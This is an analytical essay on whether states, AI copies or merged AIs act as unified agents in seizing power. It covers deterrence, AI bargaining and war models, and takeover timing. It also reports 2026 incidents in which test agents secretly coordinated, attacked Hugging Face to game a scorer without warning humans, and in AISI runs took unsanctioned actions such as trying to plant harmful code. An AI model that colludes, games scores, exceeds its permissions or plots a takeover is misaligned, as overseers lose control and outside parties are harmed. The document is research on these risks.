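### The state as a single actor

Some recent work on AI and international security treats each state as one rational actor, much as Allison's Model I does. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence. A state would fear that its rival would either gain power from the AI or lose control of it. The state would therefore sabotage the project first, perhaps starting with spying and hidden interference in training, and going as far as missile strikes on data centres if necessary. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. States that expected such attacks would have reason not to race for a monopoly.

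This kind of deterrence requires states to behave rationally, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that only rational actors should have the most destabilizing AI capabilities. But some of the sabotage they describe depends on division inside the project. A rival might blackmail an employee into corrupting a model, and some employees might release a model because they believe everyone should have access to it. They argue that security good enough to stop another superpower's spies could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. They therefore treat the state as one actor when it decides whether to race, but as many people with different loyalties when it keeps secrets. If they are right about the leaks, division makes a decisive advantage harder to gain.

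Delaney says he treats the United States and China as "unified actors making coherent decisions". He thinks this is somewhat accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many important decisions about AI. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack the American project seriously enough to delay it and, if it attacked, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent.

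The last of these estimates depends on whose view prevails in Washington. Delaney notes that hawks might escalate the conflict even if a settlement would serve the country better. If the hawks' influence reduced the chance of backing down to 30 per cent, the overall figure would fall to about 13 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also assume that states are rational and put survival first. They do so for the sake of argument, to show that the usual case for racing to superintelligence undermines itself. An AI that could overwhelm every other country's armed forces would give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, and losing control of it would be disastrous.

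They then argue that whoever controlled the AI inside the winning state, perhaps a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. A successful coup would become far more likely, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people. A race would make this worse because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, without public input.

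Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's matrix, read in the usual order, reverses these last two numbers. Restraint would then be best whatever the rival did, which contradicts the paper's own description of the dilemma.)

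Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. A state can expect 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Restraint is better if p is greater than 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so a state would need only a little trust in its rival to prefer restraint.

But these payoffs are the state's, and the person who decides may have different ones. In the paper's argument, racing is bad for the state partly because it could end democracy. For a project leader who expected to rule afterwards, that might be an advantage. Suppose he valued winning the race alone at 12 instead of 2, and every other outcome as the state does. His expected payoff from racing would then be 12p + (1 − p), or 1 + 11p, which is more than 10p for any p. He would therefore always prefer to race, even though the state faced a trust dilemma.

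So treating the state as one actor can hide the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe. Internal checks would help in this example if people who shared the state's interests could overrule the leader. They would do harm if the leader wanted restraint and a company or agency could race without permission.

### Alliances

A joint project gives several governments a chance to object. Hendrycks and colleagues compare one such proposal, an international consortium modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, to the Baruch Plan. They note that policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national project.

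Davidson and colleagues mention the Quebec Agreement as a model for sharing decisions about AI between countries. Roosevelt and Churchill signed it in August 1943. It set up a joint committee of Americans, Britons and Canadians to manage the development of the atomic bomb, and it barred the United States and Britain from using the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain therefore had a formal veto over American atomic attacks when the monopoly began.

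Britain gave up this veto in January 1948, after leading senators learned of it in 1947 and wanted it removed. Most members of Congress had not known about the agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain. The episode shows how weak a partner's rights can be when another country has the factories and the weapons. It does not show whether the veto would have restrained the United States, because Britain agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan and never had to decide whether to refuse a later request.

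Britain could still build its own bomb. Its scientists had worked on the American project and took their knowledge home, but they also needed reactors and plutonium, and Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952. A commenter on Grace's post thought a partner could leave a joint AI project much more easily, perhaps by stealing a few thumb drives.

Stealing the model might not be enough, because running it on a large scale takes many chips. Delaney notes that a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. A partner with its own data centres could therefore leave an alliance and quickly become a rival, while one that relied on an ally's data centres might gain little by leaving. The threat of leaving would give a partner with its own data centres more influence over the project, but it would also make the alliance less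 likely to keep a decisive advantage.

Joint control would probably make a project slower. Suppose three governments have to approve each major step in turn, and each government takes two weeks. A project with four such steps would wait 24 weeks, most of a six-month lead. If the governments considered each step at the same time, the wait would fall to eight weeks. Partners who feared losing their lead might also let one director, or the AI itself, make more of the decisions. This would make them faster by making them more unified, but they might find it hard to take that authority back.

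Davidson and colleagues propose ways to prevent this in any centralised project. The legislature could approve senior appointments, and several officials would have to agree to the most dangerous decisions. Courts and, ideally, allied governments would help oversee the project, and several companies could sell access to its models. They would still avoid a single project unless other risks made it necessary, because outsiders might not be capable enough to check its systems, though they accept that a single project could reduce racing and make its models harder to steal.

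A veto protects the partner that holds it, but not the countries outside the alliance. Three allied governments could agree to impose their terms on everyone else, and might be more willing to do so if none of them could use the AI against the others. The partners' own protection would last only if the AI still obeyed each partner's veto after the alliance no longer needed that partner's chips, bases or money.

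## Whether many instances, or several AIs, amount to one agent

When people control an AI, they decide whether to seize power with it, but Bostrom's comparison with the atomic monopoly concerns an AI that acts for itself. Such an AI would have no colleagues in the ordinary sense, but it would probably not be one program running in one place. A developer can run as many instances of a model it has trained as its chips allow, and several developers may have AIs of similar ability.

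*AGIs as collectives* suggests that if many copies of an AI cooperate, it may be useful to think of the whole group as one AI. Its example is the human species, which came to dominate chimpanzees because millions of people built on one another's knowledge, something no individual could have done alone. But humans also fought one another for much of that time, which suggests that a group can take over without being unified.

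### What copies have in common

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. Two instances with the same weights respond alike to the same input, apart from some randomness that developers usually add. But instances seldom get the same input. One may have spent a week negotiating with a supplier while another read security logs for a hospital. If an instance's aims depend partly on its instructions and on what it has seen, the two may have different aims by the end of the week. Developers also retrain a model in slightly different ways for different customers, which makes the weights differ too. On the other hand, a developer can update every instance at once in the same way, while a general cannot do this to soldiers' minds.

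Copies can also come into conflict when their goals are worded identically, if the goal is self-referring, meaning that it mentions its holder. If a thousand copies each have the goal "that I get the highest score", only one can succeed, and any copy that helps another is working against itself. Bostrom's hundred conspirators resemble these copies, because each wants power for himself. A thousand copies that all want to end malaria don't have this conflict, because none of them cares which copy does the work or which copies are still running when it is finished. Sixty of them could delete the other forty to free their chips, and the forty would agree if that helped end malaria.

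Self-referring goals cause conflict only over scarce things. If each copy wanted a perfect score instead of the highest one, all thousand could have it, and the easiest way might be to take control of the computer that does the scoring. They would then have a common interest in a takeover. The conflict might return afterwards if each copy wanted to keep its score for as long as possible and there were too few chips to keep them all running. A copy that foresaw this might not join the takeover, as the conspirators who expect to be expelled stay out of the group of sixty.

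Copies of an AI could also share a goal that refers to someone else. The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that copies could coordinate easily if they all served one person, even if they had nothing as precise as a utility function. If every copy wants what Alice wants, they have no conflicting goals. But Alice then decides what the copies do, so this would make one human a unified power rather than an AI acting for itself.

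*What fully automated firms will look like* applies the idea to a hypothetical Google in which AI copies of the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. Such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, meaning that no employee would pursue interests different from the employer's. This follows only if the copied executive cares about Google's profits and not about his own position. If each copy wanted to be chief executive, their interests would conflict.

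Even copies that want the same state of the world need a way to coordinate. Suppose ten copies must act at the same moment without communicating, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of judging the moment correctly. All ten will get it right only about 60 per cent of the time. Exchanging messages would solve most of this problem, and copies could probably share what they know much faster than people can. But their human overseers might read or block the messages.

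### A dilemma between two copies

Self-referring goals do not always prevent copies from cooperating. Suppose a developer suspects two copies of plotting together and questions them separately. Each can cooperate with the other copy by keeping quiet, or defect by reporting it. The table shows the scores for this standard prisoner's dilemma, with this copy's score first.

| | Other copy keeps quiet | Other copy reports |
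|---|---|---|
| This copy keeps quiet | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| This copy reports | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both copies want the highest total score, there is no dilemma, because each should keep quiet whatever the other does. When the other copy keeps quiet, the total is 6 if this copy also keeps quiet and 5 if it reports. When the other copy reports, the total is 5 if this copy keeps quiet and 2 if it reports.

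If each copy cares only about its own score, reporting seems better whatever the other copy does, since it earns 5 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. When both copies reason this way, each gets 1, although each could have had 3.

But each copy's choice is evidence about the other's. If one copy keeps quiet, the other, with the same weights and nearly the same question, will probably keep quiet too. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that it would be most glad to learn it had chosen, so this evidence counts. Let q be the chance that the other copy chooses alike. Keeping quiet is then worth 3q, and reporting is worth 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Keeping quiet is better if 3q is greater than 5 − 4q, which is true when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At 80 per cent, keeping quiet is worth 2.4 and reporting 1.8.

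This reasoning fails under causal decision theory, on which an agent should count only what its act would cause, because nothing this copy does will change the other's answer. If p is the chance that the other copy keeps quiet, keeping quiet is worth 3p and reporting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Reporting is better by 1 + p, whatever p is. A copy that followed this theory would report its twin even if it were certain that the twin would make the same choice.

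Philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, but the unity premise depends on how an actual AI would reason, and that depends on its training. Even an evidential reasoner would cooperate only while its choices closely matched the other copy's. A developer could lower q by giving the copies different instructions or histories. It could also offer a larger reward to a lone informer. If the 5 in the table became 18, the copies would keep quiet only if q exceeded 90 per cent.

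### Superorganisms

Copies that cared more about the group than about themselves would not face this dilemma. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition could produce groups of such copies, which are the superorganisms that Bostrom discusses. The paper covers brain emulations, programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general in a January 2010 talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

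Much of a superorganism's advantage would come from its freedom to copy and delete its members. It could save an emulation when it was working best, start a fresh copy from that point for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. A superorganism could also test teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best pupils as a template and delete the rest. Its members would consent to being deleted, whereas an emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape. Since anyone with enough hardware could copy a good worker, competition would drive wages down to the cost of running a copy. Even a modest advantage would then let a superorganism outbid ordinary emulations for the computers they needed to exist.

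The group could use the same methods to secure loyalty. It would choose a saved emulation, test it in staged situations, monitor its software as it ran, and copy it only when satisfied with its motives. Regularly resetting the copies to the saved state, as in Shulman's loyal army, would keep their values from drifting apart.

Shulman argues that even an emulation of an ordinary person might accept this, partly because people have different ideas of what survival requires. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a machine that destroys his body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who holds this view might regard being deleted and replaced with last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

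Shulman also shows how a selfish agent might remove its own self-referring goal. Suppose A cares only about its own future and is about to become two copies, B and C. A cares equally about both, so it has a selfish reason to make each of them care equally about both. Self-referring goals are therefore less likely to divide the copies. But A has to make this change before it is copied, and it may have neither the opportunity nor the means if its developer decides when to copy it and what the copies will be like.

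Shared goals could also remove some of the other restraints Bostrom lists. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other completely by striking first, but only by losing 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. For ordinary people, striking first would mean a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost members on captured hardware, so the losses would matter little more to it than the routine deletion of its members.

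### Drift, retraining and successors

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson answered that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Evolution has produced more agreement within a brain than within a species, and there is more agreement within a firm than within a nation. Hanson suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that every part of a large mind can consult. In a real mind, values may be hard to separate from everything else it has learned. Parts that adapt to different circumstances would then change their values too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work.

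Regular resets would prevent drift, but also much learning. Hanson notes that copies assigned to different tasks become good at them in different ways, and it may be impossible to combine what they have learned in one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. A superorganism could ask each copy to leave notes for its replacement. But if an experience changed the first copy's values, a detailed enough account of it might also change the next copy's.

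Hanson also thinks that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits Shulman describes at much lower cost. Emulations could even agree to the terms of their lives before anyone created them. He thinks Shulman has shown at most that groups of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's organizations, not that one group would cover the whole civilization.

These are good objections to Shulman's economic prediction, but they are weaker against the unity premise. A group planning to overthrow every government could not rely on courts to enforce its contracts, so shared values would matter more for a takeover than for trade. The comparison with firms and nations is also uncertain, because neither can make exact copies of a trusted worker. Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained emulation would find it somewhat easier to coordinate. Their values would have little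 time to diverge during a plot that took an afternoon, but a plot that took years would require either frequent resets or a reliable way to detect drift.

Retraining may also give instances different goals. When a developer modifies a model, the new version may have different goals from the old one, and instances of both may temporarily run side by side. Whether an old instance would gain from a takeover depends on who holds power afterwards. If the developer is about to replace it, an instance whose goal is its own high score may gain nothing. An instance whose goal is a particular state of the world gains only if its successor has the same goal, and it may be no better at checking this than its human makers are.

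Distrust of successors could therefore make an AI side with people who want to slow down AI development, but it could also make the AI act sooner. Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of taking over now, while its successor would have a 90 per cent chance. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the successor will share its goals, waiting gives those goals a 9 per cent chance of prevailing, so the AI does better to act at once, even though its attempt will probably fail. If that chance is 50 per cent, waiting gives its goals a 45 per cent chance of prevailing, so it does better to wait.

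### Merging AIs with different goals

AIs from separate projects may have different goals from the start, and resetting them will not give them a common one. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) proposed that such AIs could combine. He compared them to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they must pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each has information the other lacks. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but find it harder to make everyone in the larger company serve its owners.

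AIs might escape both kinds of cost by building a third AI whose utility function is a weighted average of theirs, then giving it all their information and property. They would need to check its goals only once, during construction. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton this way.

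Minds that could not merge might instead rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, if they could verify that everyone had done so, perhaps with the help of a trusted third party. Dai saw that this process might stop before it produced a singleton, because once only two groups remained, there would be no third party to trust.

The weights would depend on what each AI could get without an agreement. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a bargaining model by the political scientist James Fearon that gives a way to estimate this. Suppose two AIs could fight over all the world's resources, and the war would destroy a fifth of them and leave the rest to the winner. If the stronger AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original resources from fighting, and the weaker can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

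The shares the two AIs could expect from war add up to 0.80, because war would waste the other 0.20. Both would be better off with any division that gave the stronger AI between 0.48 and 0.68 than with war. For example, a 55 to 45 split would give the stronger AI 0.07 more than it could expect from war and the weaker 0.13 more.

A weighted average of goals does not necessarily produce this split. Suppose the stronger AI wants telescopes, the weaker wants forests, and each values every additional unit of resources as much as the last. If the merged AI gives telescopes a weight of 0.55 and forests 0.45, it does best by spending everything on telescopes, because each unit counts for more there. The weaker AI would never agree to that. If the value of both telescopes and forests grew only as the logarithm of the resources spent on them, the same weights would produce exactly a 55 to 45 split.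 Otherwise the two AIs would have to build a fixed division into the merged AI or, if neither minded the risk, let it draw lots with a 55 per cent chance for telescopes. Dai's formula would need this kind of addition for AIs that get no diminishing returns from resources, which are the ones that worried Bostrom most.

A more serious difficulty is making sure that the new AI has the intended goals. Engineers can already combine two models by blending their weights, but this doesn't ensure that the result will pursue a weighted mix of the originals' goals. The merging AIs would have to solve much the same problem that people face in controlling an AI. A superintelligence might manage it, but AIs only slightly more capable than people might not. If the ability to merge improved gradually, AIs could cooperate fairly well for a long time without becoming one agent.

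Handing over resources would be risky too, because the AI that went first could no longer defend itself. The two AIs could reduce this risk by building the new AI at a site both could watch and transferring their resources to it in small steps, so that neither could gain much by cheating at any point.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai responded to Hanson's hope that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need such laws. He also noted that an AI that lets people switch it off or change it may be unable to merge with one that does not, and he worried that this would put controllable AIs at a competitive disadvantage. The same obstacle to merging means that human control might keep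 AIs from becoming a single agent for as long as people could maintain it.

### Why a bargain might fail

Wars happen even though they are wasteful. Goldstein discusses two main explanations, both from Fearon's work. The parties may disagree about who would win, or be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement.

The AIs in the example above agree that the odds are 60 to 40. Suppose instead that the stronger thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, while the weaker thinks its own chance is 60 per cent. Since war would destroy a fifth of everything, the stronger expects to get 0.64 of the original total from fighting and the weaker expects 0.48. These add up to 1.12, so no division can satisfy both. With losses of a fifth, bargaining fails if the two estimated chances add up to more than 1.25. Smaller disagreements leave room for a deal, although an AI might still lose it by bluffing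 to get a better one.

Goldstein applies this to a war between AIs and humanity, and expects serious disagreement. No such war has happened, tests of AI ability are a poor guide to military strength, and people may refuse to believe that an AI could be a real opponent. AIs might understand one another better, especially if they could inspect each other's code or run joint tests. But an AI that let a rival read its code might also show the rival how to attack it.

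Promises fail most easily when power is shifting. Suppose the AIs agree on today's odds, but the stronger one's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 90 per cent next year. It could then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from war, so it would accept no less, leaving the weaker AI at most 0.28. The weaker AI can expect 0.32 by fighting today. If it cares much more about the lasting division than about this year's share, it should attack now. A permanent 55 to 45 split would be better for both, but the stronger AI cannot credibly promise to keep to it. This is the logic of preventive war, and Goldstein thinks rapid jumps in AI ability would make it especially dangerous.

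Some agreements would shift power between the AIs. If one AI accepted an off switch, or gave up the right to improve itself, it would be weaker in every later negotiation. A complete merger avoids this problem because no separate party remains to break the agreement. But the AIs would have to finish merging before either decided it was safer to attack.

### One winner or several

In a draft paper, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when the first powerful AI would be able to disable its rivals. In their simplest model, the leader prepares an attack while a second AI, which starts later, prepares a defence. The leader wins if its attack takes less time than the second AI's delay and defence combined. If the attack takes 30 days, the second AI starts 15 days late and its defence takes 3 days, the defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. If the attack takes 10 days, the leader wins. The time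 each AI takes to become powerful makes no difference in this model, as long as it is the same for both.

They give the example of someone who expects the delay to last months and both the attack and the defence to take days. On the probabilities they assign to this view, there is at least a 92 per cent chance of a single winner. Attacks are less likely in more complicated versions of the model. An AI has more reason to defend itself if it has many rivals or does not know whether it is ahead.

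The model's eight listed assumptions include that an attack succeeds only against an AI that has not finished its defence, that there is a single round of action, and that no bargain can prevent the conflict. The list omits the assumption that each AI is one actor, but the model depends on it. Suppose the leader is a group of instances that must spend 9 days agreeing on its 10-day attack. The attack then takes 19 days and comes a day too late, because the second AI finishes its defence on day 18. But if the second AI also needs 9 extra days to agree on its defence, it does not finish until day 27, and the leader wins. Internal division therefore protects a rival only if it delays the leader more than it delays the rival.

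Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think bargaining would probably fail, because the leader could accept a concession and still attack later. They think several AIs would be more likely to survive if AIs could keep to an agreement. Dai expected agreements among AIs to produce a singleton. The two predictions are compatible, since AIs could agree either to leave one another alone or to merge.

There are also reasons to doubt that a unified set of AIs would take over at all. One person, firm or state seldom holds as much as four fifths of the wealth or power in its field. AIs from competing companies would differ because of their training, and even copies of one AI might want different things if each has goals about itself. Some AIs might side with people against other AIs. An AI that could defeat humanity might also do better by trading with it, because war wastes resources and might fail, and a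 weak humanity would pose little threat.

The case for trade is plausible for an AI with modest aims that can expect to keep what it earns. It is weaker for an AI that wants control of resources far beyond the Earth, because the losses from even a very destructive war might be small compared with what it could gain. An AI that expected people to catch up would also have reason to use its advantage while it lasted. And even a weak humanity might build another powerful AI with different goals.

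A balance of power could prevent a single winner even if each AI acted as one agent. Suppose one AI has 30 per cent of all military power and five others have 14 per cent each. The leader can defeat any one of them, but three together have 42 per cent. They have good reason to combine, because the leader could otherwise defeat them one by one. Human states have often formed such coalitions against a growing power. A coalition would be less useful if the leader could win before the others noticed. But if training each new generation of AI takes three to six months, a leader only a few months ahead could complete at most one or two generations before its rivals reached its starting point.

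Better internal communication would help the leader, since an AI that passes information quickly between its parts might keep gaining from size well beyond the point where a human company becomes unwieldy. It would also help the coalition's members, but the coalition would have its own coordination problem, because its members might fear one another once the leader was gone.

AIs might also form something like a government. Goldstein imagines that they would first go on strike at companies that use AI workers, then pool money for research that benefits all AIs. They could vote online, hold common funds in digital currencies, and use cyberattacks to punish members that broke the rules. Eventually they might have their own police and taxes. Large companies run by AIs might gain similar power. He adds that AIs could fight a guerrilla war against a human government even without much organization.

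A government like this would look more like Bostrom's human organization than his unified agent. Its members could fear losing a vote, paying unfair taxes or being the next group the police disarmed. Goldstein argues that his analysis applies to one AI, a swarm of copies or a union of different AIs, because the structure of the conflict matters more than that of the parties. That may be reasonable for predicting whether a war would start, but not whether one side would stay united. He also limits the paper to AIs of roughly human-level power, so little of it applies to an AI that already has a decisive strategic advantage.

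### Which internal checks could exist among AIs

In a human government, people can veto a plan, refuse to carry it out or expose it, and factions compete for power. Each of these checks could exist among AIs, but only under particular conditions.

An AI has a veto only if it controls something the others need, such as a data centre or part of a secret key, and might sometimes want to withhold it. If three identical copies each hold a key and always decide alike, the second and third keys add no protection. AIs from different developers would give more protection, provided that none could seize another's key and that they did not merge.

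Refusal by a single instance would usually achieve little, because the others could delete it and start a fresh copy, or describe the task differently until some copy agreed to do it. Refusal would be much more effective if training had built a firm objection to seizing power into the weights that every copy shares. The plotters would then have no willing copies, and would have to retrain them or use another model.

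To expose a plan, an instance needs a reason to speak and must reach someone who will believe it and can still act. A copy that wants its own high score might inform for a reward if it trusts the developer to give one, but it might keep quiet if it reasons evidentially, as in the dilemma between two copies. A copy that wants a particular state of the world would have no use for the reward. It would speak if it thought the plan would work against that goal, perhaps because it had information the plotters lacked. Exposing the plan would not help after the AI had a decisive advantage, since nobody outside could stop it.

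Rivalry requires AIs with conflicting goals and enough power to resist each other. Copying affects this check the least, because separate projects may produce AIs that really differ. But rivalry protects people only if at least one of the rivals gains by protecting them. In the example of telescopes and forests, the two AIs could divide everything between them and leave nothing for anyone else.

If those two AIs merged, the result would be a singleton with plural aims. It would serve the goals of both original AIs, using some of the world for telescopes and some for forests. Shulman describes another route to a similar result, in which several superorganisms enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams. Each team would include copies from every member, any of which could raise the alarm, and regular resets would keep them from carrying secrets home. If more and more groups joined, the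 arrangement could become a global singleton. Together, the original AIs could prevent anyone else from challenging the order they had made, even though they had never been one agent.

People could have a share in such an order if they had enough power when the AIs made the agreement. If humanity had a 5 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources, it could expect 4 per cent of the original resources from fighting, and the AIs could expect 76 per cent. Any agreement that gave humanity between 4 and 24 per cent would be better than war for both sides. But an AI that was certain to win, and could do so without damaging anything, would have no reason to offer people a share unless their welfare was already among its goals.

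## How groups of AI agents behave today

No existing AI system is superintelligent or holds a decisive strategic advantage, so present behaviour cannot settle how a winner would act. But it can show whether many instances of one model already work towards a common aim, how they make decisions and whether any of them object. Much of the evidence comes from two incidents in July 2026 in which agents (instances that can use tools and work through long tasks on their own) did things their testers had not authorised.

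### The Hugging Face incident

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

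Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) arrived at these figures after six days at OpenAI and reported them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of one unreleased research model. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

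The agents that used the message board were a small and unusual minority. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular flaw, and some of these tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

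More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined it, though some perhaps only briefly. Roughly 500 board users never joined, and at most about 50 of them were active during the attack. Some of the rest had probably stopped running before it began. Wijk and colleagues do not account for everyone who never joined, but they describe what else agents did on the board. Agents with the same task formed small teams, and others worked on earlier joint projects or answered one another's questions.

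### What the agents wanted

Each agent had its own task and score, so its goal was at least partly about its own result. But one agent's pass did not make another agent worse off. They all wanted a general way to get a passing score on an impossible task, and a method that worked for one would probably work for the rest. This is the case in which copies each want a perfect score rather than the highest one, so they share an interest in deceiving the scorer.

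The two reports differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to steal, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and each agent could have several motives. The system classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. It classified 25 as having joined at least partly because an agent had assigned them work. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but on either account nearly all the agents expected to gain something for their own tasks.

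Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could end their own run or make their task impossible, so that the others could learn from the result. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they were not supposed to have. One that still had a very large compute budget hesitated to give it up, then reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed.

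A sacrifice of this kind does not require much altruism. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. Volunteering would lose the agent 0.01 expected passes and gain the others 3, so it should volunteer if it cares about each of them more than 1/300 as much as it cares about itself. These numbers are invented, but they show why sacrifices by agents with little to lose are weak evidence that a group would sacrifice itself as Shulman's superorganisms would.

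Other agents were less willing. One promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours until another agent pressed it to keep its word. Another had invented a way to send the group information about the scorer, but removed its own version minutes before submitting because it thought the risk to its score was too high. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless noticed no free-riding, in which agents benefit from joint work without contributing, and found only a few explicit trades.

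The agents' training may explain much of this cooperation. OpenAI trains its leading models to delegate work to one another through an official tool, and believes that the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious violations, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Training had therefore rewarded behaviour similar to what the agents did in July.

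The incident cannot show that copies cooperate because they are copies. Almost all the agents came from one model, and no mixed group of models faced the same tasks for comparison. The few instances of GPT-5.6 Sol used the same board and joined the same attack, which suggests that agents did not need identical weights to cooperate. To isolate the effect of being a copy, an experimenter would have to give an agent the same choice with partners from its own model and from other models, and vary whether it knew which kind it had.

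### Objections and warnings

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to join in after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. A second decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the access it had improperly obtained.

In one case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the board to approve or veto the message. Another agent vetoed it because it would probably be unwelcome or manipulative, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected probably took part in the attack too, so it was objecting to this one method and not to the whole project.

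No agent warned a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead. Outsiders could have acted on a warning, because OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

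These findings depend heavily on AI analysis. The investigators could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It had also taken part in the incident, so the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. The search could easily have missed a few quiet objections, but an agent that had contacted a human would have been harder to miss.

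### Roles on the message board

The group had coordinators but no permanent leader. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while the newcomer was active. Some agents split their assignments and passed parts on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to the newcomer.

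This agent assigned some of the work in the attack on Hugging Face but did not lead it. Two other agents did much of the coordinating and divided the attack into separate lines of work, though other participants chose their own. A few agents looked for volunteers who had little computing left. The group resembled a quickly assembled human organization more than a single mind, although its members needed very little persuading to join.

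### The UK institute's runs

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave agents the same hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. The most serious was a failed attempt to get harmful code into a public software project by using false identities to win over its maintainer.

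AISI gives the number of runs for two of the models and the number of actions each took. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The models seem to differ, with such actions occurring in 21 per cent of the Mythos 5 runs and 3 per cent of the Sol runs. If the ten runs with such actions had been spread at random over the two models' 78 runs, the chance of Sol having at most one would be about 2 per cent. But this calculation assumes the runs were independent, and one Mythos 5 agent's sustained activity accounted for most of the actions and affected later runs. An agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had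 created, and later agents found and used them.

Instances of the same model also behaved differently. Mythos 5 took at least one unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, so two runs chosen at random would differ in this respect about a third of the time. The instances could still all have had exactly the same goal. AISI had set up some runs wrongly, so that the agent believed it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Chance also affects which route an agent explores first, and what it finds there affects what it does next.

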